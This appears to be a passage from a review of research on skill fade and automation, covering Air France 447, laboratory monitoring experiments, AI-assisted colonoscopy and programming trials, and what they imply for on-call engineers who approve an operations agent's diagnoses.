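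These results conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they first seem to. Ebbatson measured small variations in speed during a difficult approach, while Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, mostly in easier flying. A pilot could be noticeably rusty by Ebbatson's standard and still pass Casner's. Motor and cognitive skills do differ, but most practical tasks use both, and hand-flying is partly cognitive. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they fly by predicting how the aircraft will respond, and holding a steady airspeed with one engine out takes a lot of prediction.

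The finding about recent practice may matter more for on-call work. If it applies to engineers, a senior engineer with 15 years of experience who hasn't diagnosed an incident in six months could perform worse than a less experienced colleague who handled one last week.

None of these studies gives a usable rate of decline. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, credits Casner and colleagues with finding a 30% decline in cognitive skills over four months, but they report no such decline and could not have measured one, since they tested each pilot only once. Leonidov models skill loss as R(t) = R(0)e^(-λt), where R is a pilot's skill, t the time without practice and λ the speed of forgetting. With the 30% figure, pilots would fall below 80% of their original skill, the minimum that Leonidov sets, after about 11 weeks. At that same unsupported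 rate, an engineer who handles one incident every 14 weeks would be practicing too seldom.

Leonidov's accident figures don't isolate skill fade either. Of 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airliners went out of control, 41 involved weak manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. A pilot can make any of these mistakes without having lost a skill.

### Air France 447

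The Air France Flight 447 accident shows how the different kinds of skill loss can look alike to an observer. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the accident from the flight recorders in its final report of July 2012. The flight left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009, with 228 people aboard. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in charge of the Airbus A330, which was on autopilot at 35,000 feet.

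At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings failed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. The autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the aircraft changed to a control mode without its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

The copilot who took the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed fast and lost speed. His colleague said "we've lost the speeds" and began reading out system messages in no clear order. Neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough.

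A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot switched off and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The copilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up, which made the stall worse. The BEA thinks he may have believed the aircraft was going too fast.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the failure. By then the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning had stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data behind it. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, the data became valid and the warning started again. Nobody identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off, killing everyone aboard.

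The BEA's main finding about training suggests that the copilots of Air France 447 had never learned to handle the aircraft at high altitude, although writers on automation often use the crash as an example of skill fade. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in using the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. They had practiced stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

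Some passages of the report suggest skill fade. The BEA observed that the safety system assumed pilots would still recognize an approaching stall even though they hardly ever met one. It found that training limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills," which could mean that they never learned the skills or that they lost them. An internal Air France review had found that long-haul pilots, and some pilots who had trained from scratch for the airline's jets, sometimes flew poorly. One of the copilots had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but made only nine landings, and he had flown the outward leg to Rio to keep his qualification current. None of this shows whether he or his colleague had once been better at handling such a failure.

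The BEA also identified causes outside the pilots' skills. The pilots received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director disappeared and reappeared, at times indicating that the pilot should raise the nose. Surprise disrupted the copilots' cooperation. Crews in earlier incidents had also doubted the stall warning, so the investigators thought other crews might have ignored its first brief soundings too.

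In May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the AF447 crash. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court held that the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including inadequate pilot training. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the ruling overturned a 2023 acquittal by a lower court, which had found errors but no certain causal link to the accident. Both companies said they would appeal. The conviction concerns the companies' conduct and doesn't settle whether the pilots' skills had faded.

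### What carries over to on-call work

An engineer diagnosing a software failure compares signals that may conflict, keeps track of what has changed and decides what to check next. This is much closer to cross-checking instruments and following a flight's progress than to holding an altitude. If engineers' skills fade as pilots' do, diagnosis is among the abilities they are more likely to lose.

The crew of Flight 447 saw messages about the consequences of the lost airspeed readings, such as the autopilot disconnecting, but none that identified the cause. On-call engineers face the same problem in outages where every dependent service sends an alert and the faulty one does not. The captain was also in a similar position to an engineer who takes over after an agent has tried several fixes. The BEA judged that the captain could hardly have diagnosed the problem without having seen how the situation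 developed.

The comparison with pilots is imperfect, and on-call engineers might cope better for three reasons. They can usually call a colleague, search old incident reviews or put questions to the agent itself, whereas the copilot in the 747 simulator had been told not to help. Engineers also tend to have more time than the crew of Flight 447, which left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot switched off. Finally, the pilots had stopped navigating by beacon entirely, while most engineers who work with agents still investigate some incidents.

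Other differences suggest that engineers might cope worse than pilots. Airlines train pilots to a set standard and test them regularly, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings about hand-flying assume such early mastery. Many engineers learn diagnosis informally, from whatever incidents occur during their shifts, so some may start with less skill and lose it sooner. A 747, like a process plant, also changes little from year to year, so a study of pilots can't measure the added harm from outdated system knowledge.

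The tasks also differ. In the navigation test, pilots went wrong by failing to follow the course, altitude and heading printed on a chart, but an engineer facing a novel failure has no chart to follow. The instrument faults are a closer match because pilots had to work out which readings to believe. Even then, there were few possible causes, and a quick look across the cockpit could settle two of the three cases. The engineer may have to consider causes that nobody on the team has thought of before, and no one has tested how well pilots keep that ability.

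## Laboratory evidence: judging a machine's work without doing the work

The pilots in the 747 simulator had to find the faults themselves. An on-call engineer working with an operations agent more often judges the diagnosis and fix that the agent proposes. Engineers who can no longer find a fault might still recognize a correct diagnosis. If so, skill fade would matter mainly when the agent has no good diagnosis and the engineer has to take over. If they can't, skill fade would also weaken the approval step that most vendors rely on for safety.

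Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision since the 1970s, mostly by having students monitor simple simulated machines. In a more recent experiment, nursing students judged an AI's predictions. None of the participants were on-call engineers.

### Is checking a diagnosis easier than making one?

There is a good case that checking an agent's answer is easier than finding it. In Chan and Cooper's front-end outage, an agent's answer would have spared the engineer the search. She would only have had to confirm that the new code was crashing jobs in the affected regions and that the crashes began when the errors did. Rolling back the code would then have tested the diagnosis further, because the errors should stop if it was right. Amazon's agent makes such checks easier by linking each claim to the query behind it.

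The objection is that these checks show only that the evidence is real and fits the diagnosis. The same evidence may fit another diagnosis equally well, and if the agent left that diagnosis out, the engineer has to think of it herself.

Suppose an agent blames a faulty database for a rise in errors and shows that database queries have slowed down. By Bayes' rule, if the database (D) and one rival cause (R) are the only candidates and seem equally likely beforehand, the probability that the database is at fault, given the evidence E, is

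P(D | E) = P(E | D) / [P(E | D) + P(E | R)]

An agent might blame slow queries on a faulty database, which would slow queries 90% of the time. Suppose one engineer can think of only one other cause, which would slow them 10% of the time. If she considered the two causes equally likely beforehand, she should now be 90% sure of the agent's diagnosis. A second engineer might instead wonder whether another program is flooding a healthy database with repeated requests, which would also slow queries 90% of the time. Starting from the same assumption, she should be only 50% sure. Both engineers have read the evidence correctly, but their confidence differs because they thought of different alternatives.

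A fix can work even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong. For example, restarting a server can clear an error for a while, whatever caused it.

The skill needed to check an agent's diagnosis therefore depends on the diagnosis. An out-of-practice engineer can probably verify one that predicts something no plausible alternative would, such as crashes in one newly added line of code. She will have more trouble when the symptoms have many possible causes. Agents can help by listing the explanations they ruled out, as Amazon's does, but she still has to notice if the list omits a possible explanation, which is most likely when the failure is novel.

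Mitchell and colleagues hold that a person approving an agent's actions must assess each decision as an expert in the task would. Bainbridge allowed for a less demanding arrangement, in which an operator who sees that something is wrong can call a more experienced one. An engineer working this way has to doubt a bad diagnosis but doesn't need to know the right one. This works only while someone on the team still diagnoses failures.

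### Learning by controlling and learning by watching

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested whether hands-on experience makes people better monitors. Their earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*, describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighteen students either used a control stick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. About five times in each 150-second trial, the cursor started responding differently to the controls, which made it harder to steer. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed. If they hadn't noticed after six seconds, the system went back to normal and the researchers counted a miss.

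One group controlled the cursor for three days and then watched the autopilot for three more. A second group watched first and then took control. The third group watched for all six days.

In the first three days, the students who controlled the cursor detected failures faster and more accurately than those who watched (p < 0.001 on a combined score). When they switched to watching, they kept some of that advantage and did better than students who had watched from the start (p < 0.05). The students who watched throughout showed no measurable benefit from their first three days. Watching also prepared students poorly for control. Those who moved from watching to controlling did better than complete beginners on their first day of testing, but not on the second.

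This is fairly direct evidence that doing a task teaches people something they need to supervise it. But it is more about skills people never learned than skills that faded, because the weaker monitors had never controlled the system. The former controllers began monitoring straight after controlling it, so the experiment can't show whether their advantage would have lasted for months. The students also only had to notice that something had changed, while an engineer judging a diagnosis has to consider why.

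Kessel and Wickens thought that feeling the system respond through the stick helped controllers. If so, their result would mean little for software. But *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a follow-up in which removing the stick's resistance did not make people worse at noticing failures. Kessel and Wickens had also suggested that a controller can test a hunch by moving the stick and seeing what happens. This explanation applies more easily to on-call work. An engineer who investigates for herself can change the query or shift some traffic when a result surprises her, while someone reading an agent's investigation sees only the results of what the agent tried.

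Ephrath and Curry found the opposite pattern in a 1977 study that Gawron describes. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility, controlling some directions of movement by hand and leaving others to the autopilot. They took longer to notice failures in the directions they controlled by hand, and those were the only failures they missed altogether. Gawron calls the research as a whole "both sparse and contradictory."

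The difficulty of the task may explain the disagreement. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) cites a model in which watchers detect failures faster than controllers if controlling takes a lot of attention. Landing an aircraft in zero visibility surely takes that much. By the same reasoning, an engineer busy moving traffic out of three failing locations could miss a second fault that she would have seen if an agent had moved the traffic.

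The pilots in that study already knew how to fly by hand. Their results suggest that experts can monitor well when a machine takes over some of their work, but not that people can become good monitors without hands-on experience. The results are compatible with Kessel and Wickens's finding that such experience helps monitors.

### Losing track of the situation

Bainbridge's operators came in early to build a current picture of the process. Researchers call this picture situation awareness, and it includes what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) list loss of situation awareness, decay of skill, lapses of vigilance and excessive trust in the computer as four separate problems. They expect all four in people whose job is to accept or reject a computer's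 actions, which closely describes an engineer approving proposals.

An engineer who has lost track of a service may need only a few minutes looking at its charts, but one who has lost the ability to diagnose needs practice. How quickly participants recover in an experiment is therefore a clue to which of the two they lost.

Participants monitored an automatic system better after 10 minutes of doing its task by hand in the experiment reported in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). In a flight simulation, they steered and managed fuel by hand while the automatic system watched the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. Over the first 40 minutes they missed most of its failures. Some participants then took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In one group everyone did this, while in another only those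 who had been monitoring poorly did. Once the engine task was automatic again, both groups detected significantly more failures than they had before.

The break probably restored participants' attention or taught them something about the engine task that they hadn't learned by watching. Forty minutes is hardly long enough to lose a skill, and people don't rebuild a lost one in 10 minutes. Agent-free shifts apply a similar idea to on-call work, but this experiment doesn't show whether they preserve diagnostic skill over a year, because it followed participants for only about 40 minutes after the break.

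Reliable automation makes monitoring harder. Gawron reports that in related experiments, people detected fewer automation failures when the automation was more reliable. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes the same problem for autonomous systems in general: as they become more reliable, the people overseeing them become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. In the earlier example of a team of eight, each engineer handled 36 incidents a year. If an agent proposed a diagnosis for every one and was right 95% of the time, each engineer would see fewer than two wrong diagnoses a year, so even one who read every proposal carefully would get little practice at recognizing them.

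Some experiments can't separate lost awareness from lost skill. In one from 1995, an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People who had relied on more automation took longer to make decisions after the failure and were less aware of the situation. The rank correlation with the degree of automation was -0.84 for both recovery and awareness, on a scale where -1 means that every increase in automation went with a worse result. The researchers thought awareness most likely fell because people had moved from actively working on the problem to passively taking in information. This is plausible, but people in the more automated conditions had presumably also made fewer decisions themselves before the system failed, so they may simply have been less practiced.

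Kaber and Endsley looked for a division of labor that would avoid the problem. They had 30 students clear colored boxes from a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its center. The computer gave one of ten levels of help, from none to doing everything. In two of the four 10-minute trials, the computer handed all the work back to the student three times without warning, for a minute each. Students cleared the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer carried it out. But students who had not been carrying out the work themselves recovered worse when the automation failed, according to Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which is apparently a fuller report of the same experiment. They also found that awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, so automation doesn't always reduce it.

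### What 18 experiments have in common

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or also took on later stages. The stages were gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and averaged the rank correlations.

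| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | -0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | -0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | -0.24 |

More automation generally went with better results while it worked and worse results after it broke down. The correlation of -0.34 after a breakdown measures how consistent the pattern was, so it does not mean that people performed 34% worse. Of the nine experiments that tested people after a breakdown, five found that more automation made them perform worse, three found little or no relationship, and one found that it made them perform better.

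The researchers also placed the point at which the harm becomes serious between automation that only analyzes information and automation that also chooses the action. In experiments that compared systems on either side of this point, the correlation with performance after a failure was -0.90. Many operations agents are past this point because they propose a fix along with the diagnosis, even if a person has to approve it. A team worried about this could have the agent stop at the diagnosis and let the engineer choose the fix.

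This result is limited evidence for such an arrangement. Only two of the six experiments in the comparison appear to have tested people after a complete breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The arrangement also wouldn't keep engineers in practice at diagnosis, because the agent would still do all of it. At best it would help the engineer stay aware of what was happening during the incident.

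Another reason the meta-analysis provides little evidence about skill fade is that all but four of its experiments used students, who were generally new to the tasks. They could become confused when the automation stopped, or might never have learned the manual task properly, but they had no long-held expertise to lose. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have debated these findings with Kaber, consider the meta-analysis's selection of studies reasonable but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. A large software service, where one team's change can break another team's product, is much closer to their idea of a complex system than a screen of colored boxes is.

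### When the machine offers a diagnosis

In most of these experiments, the machine ran a process and people watched for trouble. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), in *Fault management in supervisory control*, studied a task closer to an engineer's. They had 30 students on maritime courses diagnose faults in a simulated ship's systems with one of two support tools. One tool required the student to enter the symptom values before it gave advice. The other showed the correct action straight away.

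Both tools gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the one that gave the answer immediately than with the one that had them collect the symptoms first. Collecting the symptoms probably made them think about the fault, which helped them use the advice properly. If engineers are similar, they might make better decisions when an agent asks them for a few readings before presenting its diagnosis, though this would add time to every incident.

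After the researchers removed the tools, the two groups performed equally well, but the students who had entered the symptoms themselves worked through problems in a more structured way. This is one of the few laboratory results about what people can still do without the machine. The students with the more automatic tool could still solve the problems, but their less structured method might have failed on harder ones. Because the experiment compared two kinds of support, it can't show whether either group had become worse than it would have been with no tool.

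In the largest and most recent experiment, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested what happens when the machine's judgment is wrong. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed 10 real past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Accurate ratings would be high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others.

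The participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most correct AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

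The percentages compare the change in a participant's concern with how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. They don't count mistakes, so a drop can exceed 100%. As an invented example, suppose that participants working alone gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4. A result 100% worse would then be a shift of three points in the wrong direction. The most correct predictions would raise an emergency patient's rating from 7 to between 8.6 and 9. The most misleading would lower it to between 3.4 and 4.1, about what a patient in no danger would normally get. A bad enough prediction therefore wiped out the distinction that participants could make without help.

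An average would hide the effect of misleading predictions. If a tool's predictions were among the most misleading in 1 of every 20 cases and among the most correct in the other 19, participants would still do about 52% better overall, based on the midpoint of each range. Mean time to mitigate could hide bad approvals in the same way.

Adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference, and performance collapsed even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away." An operations agent's diagnosis at the top of a page of evidence could have a similar effect. But an engineer can ask the agent questions or run another query, while the participants had only a fixed display. A diagnosis that includes reasoning also gives a skeptical reader more to check than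 a percentage does.

The study measured how far wrong advice misleads people at the moment they receive it, not skill fade. Its participants had not spent months relying on the AI, and the researchers did not test whether anyone's unaided judgment got worse. They found that participants did not reliably recognize when the AI was right or wrong, and they attribute this to a change in how people think about a case rather than to a lack of effort. Lack of effort is harder to rule out, because the exercise was linked to a course and no real patient was at risk.

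Participants easily handled some of the cases that the AI got wrong when they worked on their own, so having the skill was not enough to protect them from its errors. Keeping engineers in practice may therefore fail to prevent bad approvals unless they also form a view before they read the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own judgment first. This would address the problem, but it also depends on skill, because an engineer who can no longer diagnose incidents has no useful judgment to record.

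To find out how much skill fade itself weakens checking, researchers could recruit engineers who once diagnosed incidents equally well but differ in how recently they have done so, and give them all the same mix of correct and incorrect proposals from an agent. If the out-of-practice engineers approved more of the incorrect ones, checking would depend on keeping up the skill of diagnosis. All the engineers would also need to diagnose some faults without a proposal, so that the researchers could tell a loss of skill from too much trust in the agent.

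## Studies of doctors and programmers who work with AI

Several teams have tested how well people perform without AI after using it, including doctors searching for growths in the bowel, programmers learning a new tool, and members of the public solving fractions. None tested on-call engineers, but the doctors had built up their skills over decades, unlike the students in most laboratory experiments, and the programmers did work similar to an engineer's.

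### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools analyze the video as it plays and mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the appointment date determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared the doctors' unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each center after the change to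 give doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | Off | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It fell at all four centers. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, although these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

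### What else could explain the fall

The main difficulty is that the doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. Doctors may miss more when they hurry. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took.

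Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than in the first period. They could not adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The doctors also found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although a meta-analysis of 20 trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials overstated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. Heavier workloads or different patients could equally have lowered detection both with and without AI, and the study can't separate these explanations.

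Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, and that count omits many from the first weeks, so they may have had as much unaided practice as before. Budzyń and colleagues think that relying on the AI made doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI to detect growths. If they are right, the doctors' problem was inattention more than skill fade.

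In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favorable reading. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may focus instead on exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They argue that this shift is harmless unless the AI fails and nobody has kept up the skill of spotting growths unaided. They want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. An operations team could track its mean time to mitigate in the same way.

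Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that their result "points to a genuine change in behavior", but in their reply to letters in the journal they called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (June 2026) reported no such effect in a Norwegian trial, which shared one researcher with the Polish study. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (growth) of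 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had it, but their later rate was not significantly higher than their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

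Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. Any harm might therefore wear off once people work without the tool for a while, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a lost skill. That would help an engineer who has time to readjust, but it would help less in a take-over, where there is no such time.

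The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against skill fade than it appears. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also had no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also had no comparable group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether the inexperienced doctors would have learned more that way.

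Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good kept improving. Ordinary experience over those years could have offset a loss of skill.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The best evidence from programmers concerns a skill they had not yet learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions and a function that retrieves records even when some are missing. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions.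 All of them then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

InfoQ reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody in the AI group did.

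Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, calls the group "mostly junior", which may describe their jobs. Programmers with AI scored lower at every level of experience, so years of general coding did not prevent the lower scores when the library was new to them.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which required participants to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that programmers without AI learned to debug by working through more errors, much as engineers learn to diagnose by testing hypotheses during incidents. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. Some of these errors, such as a warning that appears when a program calls a function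 but never waits for it to run, can't be fixed without understanding Trio.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
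| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people in the last row worked most like an engineer who keeps asking an agent what is wrong, and they learned the least and took the longest. But there were only four of them, and they chose to work that way, so people who were already struggling may have asked for more help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also treats the comparison between styles of use as only descriptive, although random assignment shows that having the AI lowered the average score.

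None of the participants in the trial knew Trio beforehand, so the result is about failing to learn a skill rather than losing one. It applies most directly to the newest member of an on-call team, and perhaps to an experienced engineer who inherits an unfamiliar service. The session took about an hour, and the participants' jobs did not depend on learning the library. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents than with a chat assistant, because people who use agents do less of the work themselves.

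### Learning less, forgetting faster or giving up

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment in which 55 programming students, 29 of them using AI, wrote code and were quizzed on it immediately afterward and again 48 hours later. The AI users wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69% for the others, but they scored lower on both the first quiz (41% against 53%) and the second (39% against 52%). Neither group forgot much between the quizzes, so the AI users scored lower on the second because they had learned less during the task, rather than because they forgot faster.

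A study by Sankaranarayanan (2026) comes closer to a situation where AI takes over the work. As *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarizes it, people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use included support for learning (scaffolding). When both groups then had to maintain software without AI, the unrestricted users failed 77% of the time and the scaffolded users 39%. Maintenance, like on-call work, involves making sense of an existing system. These figures compare two ways of using AI, so they don't show how either group would have done if it had built the software unaided.

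Unaided performance can also suffer when people already know how to do the task. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems. Some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers, which the researchers later removed without warning. In the first experiment, participants who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who never had it. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with the assistant could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

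A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank but remained significant, with AI users solving 71% of the problems and people without AI solving 77%. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst. They solved 65% and skipped more problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. As in the Trio trial, people chose how to use the AI, though here the groups had started with similar scores.

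The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues think the participants had come to expect immediate answers and lost some willingness to struggle. This reluctance could matter as much as lost knowledge when an engineer faces a novel failure, because the first few hypotheses are often wrong. But the participants received the same pay whether they tried or not, and an engineer with customers offline has a much stronger reason to keep going.

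The effect of AI on skill also depends on who does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes one with about a thousand high-school students in which an AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%. A modified tutor that guided students reduced the harm, according to Liu and colleagues. In another trial from the review, 968 people practiced empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. Their skill improved by almost one standard deviation, a large gain. The equivalent in operations would be an agent that watches an engineer diagnose a fault and comments on the attempt.

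In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) propose a less demanding approach to work that agents have already taken over. Their prototype, SHIELD, reads a coding agent's reasoning, picks out a concept that the programmer may not know and queues a question about it for the programmer to answer later. The programmer would then learn from the agent's work some of what they missed by not doing it themselves. The researchers have not yet tested SHIELD's effect on learning.

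### Feeling competent and being competent

People's own estimates are a poor substitute for these tests. *Using Biometrics* also summarizes a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Engineers asked whether the agent had affected their skills might give equally unreliable answers.

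Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, found a similar mismatch among students and academic staff, most of whom used ChatGPT every day. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 47.8% of answers were correct, and participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Only 23 people took part in that round. The study also had no comparison group, so the researchers can't tell whether AI caused the overconfidence, since people often overestimate themselves on hard problems anyway.

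AI can also teach people something false. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call this mis-skilling, the acquisition of a flawed ability that looks like a real one. They cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did, and the students' confidence no longer reflected whether they were right. An engineer who studies an agent's persuasive but mistaken postmortem could apply the wrong lesson in the next outage. Mis-skilling would persist after the AI was gone, unlike the errors the nursing students made on the spot when AI predictions misled them.

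People sometimes notice what they have missed. In the Trio trial, the AI group reported learning less than the other group, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Such gaps may be easier to notice right after failing a quiz than after months of incidents that an agent resolved.

Longer studies of professional programmers tend to measure opinions or activity instead of ability. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) tracks how engineers perceive their work and productivity. *Evolving with AI* (2026) includes two years of logs from programmers' editing software, in which AI users debugged about as often as before, while people who didn't use AI debugged less over time. However, the logs don't show who found the faults, and starting a debugger often doesn't necessarily make a programmer better at debugging.

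Only the two colonoscopy studies measured how well professionals performed without AI on a skill they had used for years, and their results conflict. The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work is more consistent, but it comes from sessions of about an hour. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | People | Task without AI | Design | Fade or failure to learn | Distance from on-call diagnosis |
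|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced endoscopists | Finding adenomas | Before and after, not randomized | Possible fade, or inattention | Far: spotting growths on video, though by experts at work |
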